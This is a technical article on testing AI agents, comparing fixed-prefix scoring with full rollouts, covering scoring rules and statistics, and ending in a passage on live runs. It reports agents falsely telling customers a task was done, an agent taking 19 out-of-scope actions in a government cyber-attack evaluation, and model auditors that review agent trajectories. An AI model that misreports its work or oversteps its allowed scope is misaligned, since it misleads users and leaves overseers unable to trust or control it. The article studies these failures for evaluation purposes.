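# Testing AI agents on fixed trajectory prefixes and on full rollouts

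## Two ways to sample an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that acts in an environment over several steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment may be a web browser, an airline's booking system or a computer's file system. Most actions are tool calls, in which the agent names a small program, such as one that searches for files, and supplies its arguments.

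Researchers and developers test agents in two main ways. In a fixed-prefix test, or offline sampling, the evaluator gives the agent a recorded history and looks only at what it would do next. In a full rollout, or online sampling, the agent starts from the beginning of the task, takes every action itself and deals with the results.

The two tests can give very different results for the same model. Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, trained two small models to carry out textbook graph algorithms one action at a time. On Borůvka's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the points of a network, both models chose the correct next action about 93% of the time when they started each step from a correct state. When they ran the whole algorithm on their own, they reached the right answer on only 21%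 and 25% of the test graphs. The gap was much smaller on breadth-first search, a simpler procedure for visiting the points of a network, where one of the models scored 99.9% on single steps and 97.3% on complete runs.

### Terms and notation

A step consists of one action and the result that comes back. Let $x$ stand for the task, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for its result, which researchers often call the observation. The history at step $t$ is everything that the agent has received or done by the time it must choose $a_t$:

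$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to describe a benchmark for models that grade an agent's individual actions. If the user adds a request midway, that request also becomes part of the history.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task. It differs from the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the final state of the environment. An agent may end its trajectory by telling a customer that their flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

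The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of test and training environments, defines it as a mapping from histories to probabilities, so that $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. Sampling an action means drawing one from this distribution, and two draws from the same history may differ. The policy uses the history because the agent usually cannot see the full state of the environment. For instance, it may have to work out from earlier results which folder it is in. The agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model, which carries out the tool calls and passes back the results. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and this software together.

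A reference trajectory is a recorded correct solution whose actions serve as the answer key. A star marks its parts, so $a_t^*$ is the reference action at step $t$ and $h_t^*$ is the reference history before that step. The prefix is the part of a recorded trajectory that comes before the step under test.

### The two protocols

In the standard fixed-prefix test, the evaluator gives the agent the reference history and samples one action:

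$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t^*)$$

The evaluator compares $\tilde{a}_t$ with $a_t^*$ and marks it correct or incorrect, but does not execute it. To test the next step, the evaluator adds the reference action and its recorded result to the history, whatever the agent answered, and samples again. Step accuracy is the share of tested steps at which the agent's action is marked correct. Podstawski calls this procedure teacher-forced evaluation, after a training method in which a model always receives the correct previous output in place of its own.

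A full rollout needs a working environment. The evaluator supplies only the task, and the agent samples each action from the history it has produced so far:

$$\hat{a}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{h}_t), \qquad \hat{h}_{t+1} = (\hat{h}_t, \hat{a}_t, \hat{o}_t)$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ is the result the environment returns after carrying out $\hat{a}_t$. The action may change the environment, and it always changes the history. The loop continues until the agent stops or reaches a step limit, and the evaluator then checks whether the attempt reached the goal. Task success is the share of attempts that did.

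At step 1, the agent receives the same input under both protocols, because the history contains only the task. The inputs can differ from step 2 onwards.

The prefix can include errors. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in which a required tool fails before the tested model writes anything, then checked whether the model claimed more than the evidence allowed. This is still a fixed-prefix test because the model did not choose the earlier steps.

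### An example: copying two files

A case that Li and colleagues describe in ToolPRMBench shows how the protocols differ. It comes from the multi-step tasks of a benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, created to test whether models call tools correctly. A user asks an agent to find all files with "test" in their names, and then to copy the images and text files among them into a folder called backup_tests. The copying tool, `cp`, accepts only files and destinations in the current directory. The agent must therefore first change directory with `cd`, which moves one folder at a time. In a slightly adapted version, the reference trajectory has five steps:

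| Step | Reference action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find names containing "test" | Paths of an image, a document and the folder backup_tests |
| 2 | `cd` to projects | The agent is in projects |
| 3 | `cd` to photography | The agent is in photography, where both files are |
| 4 | `cp` the image to backup_tests | Image copied |
| 5 | `cp` the document to backup_tests | Document copied |

Suppose an agent finds the files but doesn't change directory. At step 2 it calls `cp` with the full path of the image. The call fits the user's request but breaks the tool's rules.

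In the fixed-prefix test, the evaluator marks step 2 as wrong and discards the call. The history for step 3 shows a move to the projects folder that the agent never made. With that hint, the agent may well move on to photography. At steps 4 and 5 it is already in the right place and only has to name the files. It scores four steps out of five, a step accuracy of 80%.

In a rollout, the environment executes the faulty call and the tool returns an error. The agent may read the error, change directory twice and copy both files. The task then succeeds, with the files where the user wanted them, though the agent took six actions and the reference took five. The agent may instead repeat the same call several times, or stop and tell the user that the backup is complete while the folder is still empty. An agent can have the same 80% step accuracy whether or not it recovers, because none of the histories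 in the fixed-prefix test contained the error message.

The test therefore makes the agent that recovers look worse than it is, because it counts a mistake against the agent that the agent would have repaired. It makes the other agent look better than it is, because that agent scored at steps 3, 4 and 5 from positions it would not have reached alone.

An agent can lose marks without making a mistake. If it changes directory correctly but copies the document before the image, strict comparison with the answer key marks step 4 wrong, and this agent also scores 80%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reference trajectory is not always the only valid solution, and they used a panel of LLMs to filter out mislabelled actions. Rollouts reduce the problem because an evaluator can check the final state and ignore the route, but a success criterion can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that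 Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

Both endings of the example occur often in practice. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of these errors without outside help. The rate was 54.8% in the desktop and browser tasks of the OSWorld benchmark and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed the airport code there. It noticed the problem one step later and, three steps after that, reopened the airline's site to resume the search. A fixed-prefix test would have recorded the wrong click but not the recovery. The researchers counted an error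 as resolved if the agent removed it, even if the agent then failed the task. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the rates may differ today.

False reports of success are common too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 1,730 failed customer-service runs from the benchmark tau2-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the action in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani sorted the runs by the wording of the agent's last message, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. An evaluator who relied on the agent's account would have missed many of these failures, so a rollout is informative only if somebody inspects the outcome.

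### Distribution shift and compounding error

In the copying example, the fixed-prefix test measures what the agent does at step 3 when it is in the projects folder and its history contains no errors. When the agent runs by itself, it never reaches that state. At step 3 it is still in the starting folder, and the latest entry in its history is an error message. This difference between the histories used in a test and those the agent produces by itself is called distribution shift. Because of it, an agent that scores high on one kind of history may not score high on the other.

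The problem is older than LLM agents. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes it for programs that learn a task by copying an expert. In one of the paper's experiments, the task was steering a car in a racing game. A program that has studied only the expert's driving has seen only the views that an expert sees. Once it makes a mistake, it may face views that are absent from the expert's record, where it hasn't learned what to do.

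Agents can leave the reference path very early. *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use clinical tools, reports the share of runs that still match the reference after each step. The highest share for any model was 34% after the first step, 18% after the second and 2% after the third. In a fixed-prefix test on such tasks, nearly all the later histories would therefore be ones that the agent does not produce itself. Leaving the path is not necessarily an error, since the agent that copies the document first has also left it and has done no harm.

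Errors compound when an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more harmful. If the agent stays in the wrong folder, it copies neither the document nor the image correctly. If it then wrongly reports success and deletes the originals at the user's request, the files are lost. In the worst case that Ross and colleagues analyse, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

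A record of failure can make the next failure more likely. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment with very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) in which leaving a failed call in the history raised the probability of the same call from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. This suggests that the wording of the error message may matter a good deal for the copying agent, although larger models may react differently.

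*ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step medical diagnosis, directly compares the two kinds of history. OpenAI's model o3-mini received either the correct diagnostic impression from the previous step or its own. At the third step, on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.82 with the correct impression and 0.03 with its own in one version of the task, and 0.83 and 0.06 in the other. The model formed a wrong impression at some point in 275 cases, about 90% of the test set, and recovered in none of them. In contrast, about half of the computer-using agents' errors were repaired. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong click produces a visibly wrong page, whereas a wrong diagnosis is given back to the model as an accepted fact.

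Podstawski notes that a run requiring every action to be correct will fail more often than a single step does, even if earlier mistakes don't influence later ones. A gap between step accuracy and task success therefore does not prove that errors compound.

### The other meaning of "offline" and "online"

Many engineering guides use "offline" and "online" for a different distinction. In LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, part of the documentation for a testing platform, offline evaluation means testing before release on a prepared dataset, and online evaluation means monitoring live traffic, for which no reference answers exist. Langfuse's *Evaluation Overview* also uses the terms to separate development from production. These definitions don't specify whether the agent's own actions determined what it saw next.

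The same test can be offline in one usage and online in the other. Running a new agent on complete tasks in a simulated shop before its release is offline evaluation in LangChain's sense but online sampling in ToolPRMBench's. Academic usage also varies. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "offline" only for static datasets and "online" for both simulations and live monitoring. A test that uses data from live traffic can still be a fixed-prefix test. For example, an engineer can cut off a logged customer conversation before one of the agent's actions and ask a new model for the next action. This is not a rollout, because the new model chose none of the earlier actions and nobody executes its answer.

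## Building and scoring a fixed-prefix test

A fixed-prefix test needs recorded solutions, a way to divide them into test items and a rule for which answers count as correct. Most public examples test agents that operate websites and phone apps, because ordinary people can record themselves doing such tasks. An action in these tests is usually a click, a scroll or typed text, and the result is a new screen.

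### Recording and cutting trajectories

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built an early large test of this kind. They hired crowdworkers to propose tasks on 137 real websites and carry them out in a browser that saved the page at every step. The researchers then checked all 2,411 demonstrations. They discarded 61, rewrote 390 task descriptions to fit the recorded actions, and removed unnecessary steps from 187 demonstrations. The average task took 7.3 actions.

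*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop et al., 2024) describes AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps. The annotators wrote down the goal of each task, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings. Before every action, they typed a short instruction for that action, such as "set the hours to 6". An evaluator can therefore test the same step twice, once with only the goal and once with the step's own instruction.

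The evaluator next cuts each trajectory just before each step to be tested. Cutting a five-step trajectory before every step gives five test items, and the last item's history contains those of the other four. Testing only some of the steps takes less computation, but the selection affects the score. Many phone tasks begin on the same home screen, so a test can contain too many near-identical first steps. For this reason, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed some early steps from part of their training data in *GUI-Libra*, a study of how to train agents that operate screens.

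A fixed-prefix test also needs a final step that checks whether the agent stops when the task is finished. AndroidControl's recordings had no action for stopping, so Li, Bishop and colleagues added one at the end of every trajectory. In *MobiBench*, a test built from recorded phone tasks, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) found that GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate phones, got every step right in none of the tasks. When they left out the steps of opening the app and declaring the task finished, it got every step right in 36% of them.

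### Rebuilding the history and sampling

Testers must convert a recorded history into input that the tested model can read. This usually means shortening it, since a page in Mind2Web has more than 1,000 elements on average. Li, Bishop and colleagues gave their agent a description of only the current screen, followed by a list of its earlier actions described in words.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, present a current example of the whole procedure. Their toolkit, GUIEvalKit, runs more than 30 models on five sets of recorded phone tasks. It applies a conversion $\phi$ to each recorded action and screen, so that at step $t$ the model receives

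$$\left(x,\ \phi(a_1^*, o_1^*),\ \ldots,\ \phi(a_{t-1}^*, o_{t-1}^*)\right)$$

The conversion accounts for limits such as the number of screenshots a model can accept. It can't supply the notes the model would have written to itself at earlier steps, although the toolkit's semi-online mode restores some of them.

The wording of the history changes the results. Im and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the same screens with two versions of the history. It chose an acceptable action at 74.7% of steps when given a raw list of earlier outputs, and at 81.1% when given a short summary of what each earlier action had changed on the screen. *ScaleTrack* (2025) notes that earlier papers had described past actions in different ways on AndroidControl's goal-only test, so their scores were not strictly comparable.

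The evaluator then samples an action from the model. At a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the output, the model gives its most probable answer. At higher temperatures, repeated samples show how likely the model is to choose each action. Researchers often report Pass@1, the share of steps at which a single sample matches the recorded action, and Pass@4, the share at which at least one of four samples does.

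### Matching actions and averaging scores

Two clicks on the same button rarely have identical coordinates, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether an action matches the recorded one. Deng and colleagues scored the chosen element and the operation separately, and counted a step as successful only if both were correct. For the operation they used F1, a measure of word overlap that penalises both missing and extra words. Operation F1 can mislead on its own. *Ponder & Press* (2024) points out that an agent that always answers "click" scores above 80% on Mind2Web, because most of the recorded actions are clicks.

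GUIEvalKit reports a similar pair of measures. Type match requires the right kind of action, and exact match also requires the right details. In Qu and colleagues' training experiments on HyperTrack, their dataset of Chinese apps, a click had to land inside the box the annotator had drawn around the target, a scroll had to go in the recorded direction, and typed text had to be identical to the recorded text. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, another model trained for phones, scored 82.8% on type match and 54.3% on exact match in the toolkit's HyperTrack test, so at more than a quarter of the steps it chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong.

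Some evaluators accept any click within a fixed distance of the recorded point. Yang and colleagues object that buttons vary greatly in size, so the same distance may be too strict on one screen and too lenient on another. They instead find the screen element nearest to the predicted point and check whether it is the recorded one.

The evaluator must also decide what to do when a model has no command for a recorded action, such as opening an app by name. GUIEvalKit keeps only steps where the predicted action exists in both the model's and the benchmark's command sets. Qu and colleagues also excluded all app-opening steps from their AndroidControl and HyperTrack results.

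Such choices can outweigh the differences between models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model for operating screens, scored 93.0% on AndroidControl with step instructions in Qu and colleagues' test. It scored 48.5% in Yang and colleagues' test, which used a smaller, filtered set of steps and a common procedure for all models. The published results do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap. A step accuracy is hard to interpret without the prompt, the matching rule and the list of excluded steps.

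There are several ways to average the results. Suppose trajectory $i$ has $n_i$ tested steps, of which $c_i$ are correct, and there are $K$ trajectories. The evaluator can pool all steps or give every trajectory equal weight:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

If an agent gets both steps of a two-step task right and five steps of a ten-step task right, its pooled accuracy over all 12 steps is 58%, and its macro average over the two tasks is 75%. Deng and colleagues report macro averages.

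Accuracy by position is the share of correct answers at step 1, at step 2 and so on. Only the longer tasks have a step 10, so lower accuracy at later steps may mean that long tasks are harder. Comparing positions within trajectories of similar length avoids this problem.

For whole episodes, GUIEvalKit reports progress and success rate. Progress in such tests usually means the share of an episode before the first mismatch, and success means that every step matched. Success in this sense was rare in Mind2Web, even for agents that did fairly well on single steps. On new tasks from familiar websites, one of Deng and colleagues' models got 52.0% of steps right, but got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. This differs from task success in a rollout because the agent received the correct history at each step. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) used the same offline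 measures and added tests on live websites to assess whole tasks.

### When several actions are valid

The main fault of this scoring is that an agent loses a mark for a valid action if the annotator took a different one, as in the file-copying example.

This can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that policies A and B face the same history and choose among three actions with these probabilities:

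| | Recorded action | Another valid action | Invalid action | Expected score | Chance of a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 50% | 95% |

Policy A scores ten points higher, yet it makes eight times as many mistakes. If $\eta(h)$ stands for the probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one, its true chance of acting correctly is

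$$\pi(a^* \mid h) + \eta(h)$$

The test measures only the first term. A match shows that an action was valid, but an action that doesn't match may also be valid. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability. They also use $\eta$ in a theorem about task success.

The problem remains without random sampling. At a temperature of zero, both policies choose the recorded action and score 100%, which hides A's frequent errors. If B's probabilities shifted slightly, to 0.45 for the recorded action and 0.50 for the other valid one, its score at this step would fall to zero.

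Im and colleagues found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in 508 phone tasks. From this they infer that a test with one recorded answer has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure assumes that an agent picks evenly among the valid actions, but agents and annotators probably share a preference for the obvious one.

In their comparison on about 100 tasks, an agent based on GPT-4.1 matched the single recorded action at every step in 16.2% of tasks. When the test accepted any valid action, the figure rose to 34.0%. Human judges who examined complete live runs of the same agent put its success rate at 32.3%. *ScribeAgent* (2024) likewise found that the standard scoring on Mind2Web underestimated its agent, and reports that task success and element accuracy rose by an average of 8% after allowing for the faults it had identified.

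### Wrong labels and the corrected AndroidControl

A match shows that an action was valid only if the label is right. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's labels have the wrong action type or coordinates. Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots, lists past actions in a symbolic code unlike anything a user would write, so the same researchers had a model rewrite them as ordinary sentences.

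AndroidControl-v2 is meant to be a cleaner version of the AndroidControl test. It was built from 500 steps that earlier researchers had sampled. The model Qwen3-VL-32B checked whether each recorded action fitted the annotator's instruction for it, and the 398 steps that passed were kept. The suspect steps were removed instead of relabelled, so the new test may be easier than the old one. It may also favour models that read screens in the same way as Qwen3-VL-32B.

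The 20% estimate is somewhat uncertain. In Qu and colleagues' test on the original AndroidControl, the best model matched 95% of the labels when it had step instructions. If a fifth of those labels were plainly wrong, an agent that acted correctly could not have matched so many. The looser or different matching rules may have allowed small coordinate errors, the excluded app-opening steps may have contained many of the faults, or the model may have learned the annotators' habits from similar data.

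These are some of the scores on AndroidControl-v2:

| Model | Goal only, Pass@1 | Goal only, Pass@4 | Step instruction, Pass@1 | Step instruction, Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 69.4% | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 72.9% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 70.6% | 88.9% | 91.7% |

UGround is a grounding model, meaning it finds the place on the screen that fits a description. In the first row, GPT-5 chooses the action and UGround supplies the coordinates.

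GPT-5 gains 24.9 points when it receives the instruction for each step. The instruction reduces the need to plan, but it also reveals which of several valid actions the annotator took, so the gap combines planning errors with ambiguity in the answer key. GPT-5's accuracy rises from 74.1% to 88.4% on action type and from 74.4% to 93.7% on locating the target. Either cause would raise both scores, so they don't show how much each contributes.

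In MobiBench's results, slightly under half of the episodes with a valid action at every step also matched the record at every step. If those episodes lasted four to nine steps, and each valid action was equally likely to differ from the record, then between 8% and 17% of the valid actions differed. At the same rate, GPT-5's 61.3% would correspond to a valid action at 67% to 74% of steps. Ambiguity would then explain between a fifth and a half of the gap, and weak planning would explain most of the rest. This estimate applies numbers from one agent and set of apps to another, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

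The Pass@4 scores are weaker evidence against ambiguity. If GPT-5 varied its choices among all the valid actions, three extra attempts should often produce the recorded one, but they add only 8.1 points. This small gain does not rule out ambiguity, because a model could choose the same valid alternative in all four attempts.

People could directly check whether GPT-5's actions would have advanced the task when they differed from the recorded ones. This would take little work because they would need to review only about 154 of the 398 steps, provided the remaining labels are sound. The 13.8% of steps where GPT-5 failed to match the record even with instructions need another explanation, such as a misplaced click or a remaining label error.

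### Accepting more than one answer

The most direct remedy is to record a set of valid actions for each step. Im and colleagues asked two models to propose every action that could reasonably advance the task at each step of existing trajectories. Annotators added missing actions and removed bad ones, and three annotators then voted on each step. The agent scores a point if it chooses any action in the set. As in the standard test, the history then continues with the recorded action and screen.

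That last rule also introduces an error. The recorded route is often the shortest, so an agent that starts on a longer route is put back on the short one at the next step. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the GPT-4.1 agent's success rate was 47.9% on the test but 17.4% according to human judges. On the tasks with the simplest screens, the test result was slightly too low, at 41.9% against 46.5%. Im and colleagues report 94.7% agreement with human judgement overall. This figure seems to come from comparing the two overall success rates, 34.0% and 32.3%, since they differ by 5.3% in relative terms. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such totals, so the figure does not establish that the test and the judges agreed about individual tasks.

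Semantic matching accepts actions that mean the same thing even if they differ in form. It works well for clicks on different parts of one button but is riskier for text. When training their agents, Yang and colleagues accepted typed text if its F1 score against the recorded text exceeded 0.5. That rule would match "book a table for Friday" with "book a table for Sunday", since four of the five words agree. Grouping clicks by distance can also treat different actions as the same. Qu and colleagues counted nearby clicks as one decision and found that this merged clicks on different small buttons on a crowded page.

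A model can also judge whether an unrecorded action would have been valid. This method scales easily, but the judge may reject good actions. Im and colleagues tested a similar method, in which GPT-4.1 reviewed its own proposed actions before they were scored. Only 53% of the actions it flagged as errors were wrong. The reviews corrected 80 errors but replaced 127 correct actions with wrong ones.

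Several judges may do better than one. Qu and colleagues had three models vote on whether an agent's action agreed with its stated reasoning. The vote was right in 89.8% of 648 hand-labelled cases, compared with 80.6% to 88.0% for the individual judges. However, consistency is easier to judge than validity, because an action that agrees with the stated reasoning may still be wrong. An evaluator who uses a model judge should have people label a sample of the same decisions and report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an action.

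Sampling several actions per step gives a better estimate of the agent's action probabilities, but it does not correct the answer key. In the example above, policy A has a Pass@4 of $1 - 0.40^4$, or 97.4%, and policy B has $1 - 0.50^4$, or 93.8%, so the worse policy still scores higher. Pass@4 also credits an agent for one good attempt in four, although a running agent normally executes only one action at each step. Repeated sampling is more useful with a set of accepted actions, because the share of valid samples then estimates the probability that the agent takes a valid action at that step.

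### Uncertainty when steps share a trajectory

Steps from one trajectory are not independent samples, because they share a task, an app and an annotator, and their histories overlap. If an agent misunderstands the goal or cannot read an app's menus, it will probably fail at several of these steps, even though the evaluator resets the history each time. A hundred steps from ten trajectories therefore contain less information than a hundred steps from a hundred trajectories.

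The usual remedy is to treat the trajectory as the unit of sampling. For pooled accuracy $\hat{p}$, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(c_i - \hat{p}\,n_i\right)^2}$$

and a 95% interval is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ when there are many trajectories. The term in brackets is the difference between the number of correct steps in a trajectory and the number expected from the average. If errors bunch together, these differences are large and the interval widens.

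If four trajectories of five steps each have 5, 5, 1 and 1 correct answers, accuracy is 60%. The formula for independent steps gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the clustered formula gives 23. Four trajectories are too few for a reliable interval from either formula, but they show how much clustering can affect the standard error. An evaluator can also compute a bootstrap interval by drawing whole trajectories at random with replacement, recomputing the accuracy, repeating this several thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results.

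For trajectories of similar length, clustering multiplies the variance of the accuracy estimate by about $1 + (\bar{n} - 1)\rho$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of steps per trajectory and $\rho$ is the correlation between two steps of the same trajectory. One of AndroidControl's test sets has 3,897 steps from 721 trajectories. At 60% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would be ±1.5 points if the steps were independent, ±2.1 points with a correlation of 0.2, and ±2.8 points with a correlation of 0.5.

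The right unit for grouping results depends on the claim. AndroidControl has another test set for apps absent from the training data, with 631 trajectories from only 64 apps. To claim that an agent will work on new apps in general, the evaluator should group the results by app. A further set covers new app categories, but it has only four, too few to say much about categories in general. These sets also share trajectories, so their results are not independent.

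Repeating a test with new random seeds measures how much the result varies because of randomness in the model's output. Qu and colleagues ran GUI-Owl-7B with eight seeds on the same 419 episodes and report a 95% interval for progress of 18.7% to 19.3%. This narrow interval applies only to those episodes and does not show how the result would change with other tasks.

To compare two models, the evaluator should subtract their numbers of correct steps within each trajectory and calculate the confidence interval from those differences. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. When given only the goal, GUI-Libra-8B leads GPT-5 by three points, or 12 steps out of 398. Even if those steps were independent, the interval around each score would be nearly ±5 points, so the ranking is uncertain unless a paired comparison supports it.

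### Cost, repetition and side effects

Fixed-prefix tests are faster and easier to run than live ones because they don't need a running environment. Im and colleagues found live evaluation about five times slower than their offline test. The live benchmark AndroidWorld needed 17,458 lines of code to set up the checks for its 116 tasks, and an app update can break such checks. With a fixed history, no step depends on the agent's previous answer, so the evaluator can run all the steps at once.

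Saved histories also let an evaluator give a new model exactly the same inputs a year later, even if the website has changed or disappeared. The model's answers may still vary because of random sampling or unannounced changes to a hosted model. Because every model gets the same screen after the same actions, evaluators can make paired comparisons. In a rollout, two agents may reach different screens after their first actions and then have no later steps in common.

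The test has no side effects because nobody executes the agent's answer, so an evaluator can cut a trajectory just before a payment or a deletion and see what the agent would do. The evaluator can also sample the same decision hundreds of times. Qu and colleagues drew 512 samples at each of 3,438 steps, or about 1.8 million actions for one model in one setting, without operating a phone.

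## Running full rollouts and finding the first error

Because every action in a full rollout takes effect, the evaluator must control the starting state and check what the agent leaves behind. If the run fails, the evaluator must also search the trajectory for the step that caused the failure.

### Setting up the runs

Every run should start from the same state, so evaluators restore a saved copy of the database or computer before each attempt. Otherwise, an agent that has to book the last seat on a flight may find that the previous agent has already booked it.

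Many tasks also need a user who answers questions and makes choices. A second LLM usually plays this user, following written instructions about what the user wants and knows. If the simulated user gives the wrong booking number or forgets a condition, the agent can fail without having made a mistake. Some evaluators also have a model simulate the tools, which saves building an environment but adds another source of error.

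Each run needs a limit on steps, time and money, because a stuck agent may repeat the same call indefinitely. The limit affects the score, so evaluators should publish it with the result. An agent that typically needs 35 steps will fail most tasks under a limit of 30 but may pass them under a limit of 50.

When the run ends, a program inspects the final state. In the file-copying example, it would check that the backup folder contains both files and that the originals are still in place. Without the second check, an agent that moved the files instead of copying them would pass.

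The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses rollouts to measure hacking ability. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No earlier model had finished the attack, so a success rate would have scored them all at zero regardless of how many steps they completed.

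### Repeated runs and the margin of error

The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators summarise $k$ runs of a task in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

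Pass@k suits an attacker who can keep trying or a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a customer-service agent, which has to treat every customer correctly.

If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded, the usual estimates are

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

These are the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain at least one success and the share that contain only successes. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, so for $k=3$ the shares are 71% and 0.8%.

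Evaluators should calculate both measures for each task and average the results across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance on every task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With four runs per task, the first agent has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, while the second scores 50% on both.

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of tasks. If an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points. Halving that margin takes 400 tasks.

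Running the same tasks again helps less. If an evaluator draws $K$ tasks from a larger population and runs each one $m$ times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{w}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. If the agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the others, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.16 and $w$ is 0.09. With 100 tasks, going from one run per task to five narrows the interval from ±9.8 points to ±8.3, but 500 runs on 500 different tasks would narrow it to ±4.4.

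Repeated runs are still necessary for estimating pass^k and for any claim about a single task. Claims about a single task need many runs. For example, three successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate, using Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for small samples.

### Wrong scores and hidden harm

A run can fail even when the agent makes no mistake. A web page may time out, or the checking program may accept only one spelling of a name. Evaluators can catch many of these faults in advance with two dummy agents. One replays a known solution and should pass, and the other does nothing and should fail. If ten of 100 tasks turn out to be impossible and an agent passes 50, it has passed 56% of the working tasks.

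When a fault appears during the test, the evaluator should repeat every affected run. Repeating only the failures would inflate the score, because some of them would succeed by chance the second time.

A successful run can mislead too, because a check of the final state does not cover the steps that led to it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money without first confirming the recipient's account and the amount. If both happen to be right, the final balances are correct and the run passes. The network attack test had a similar gap, because AISI did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

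Evaluators can add rules about the steps an agent takes, such as no payment before confirmation, or have a model audit the whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues tested such auditors on trajectories that averaged 24 steps, most of them synthetic. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at separating unsafe runs from safe ones, and trained people scored 91. When the auditor also had to locate each unsafe action to within three steps and assign it to one of five types, the model scored 46 and people 82. On these results, a model auditor is more useful for flagging a run than for explaining what went wrong in it, though newer models may do better.

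### Side effects of live runs

Harmful steps in a rollout can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The internet connection was part of the design, so the agents did not break out of their isolated machines.

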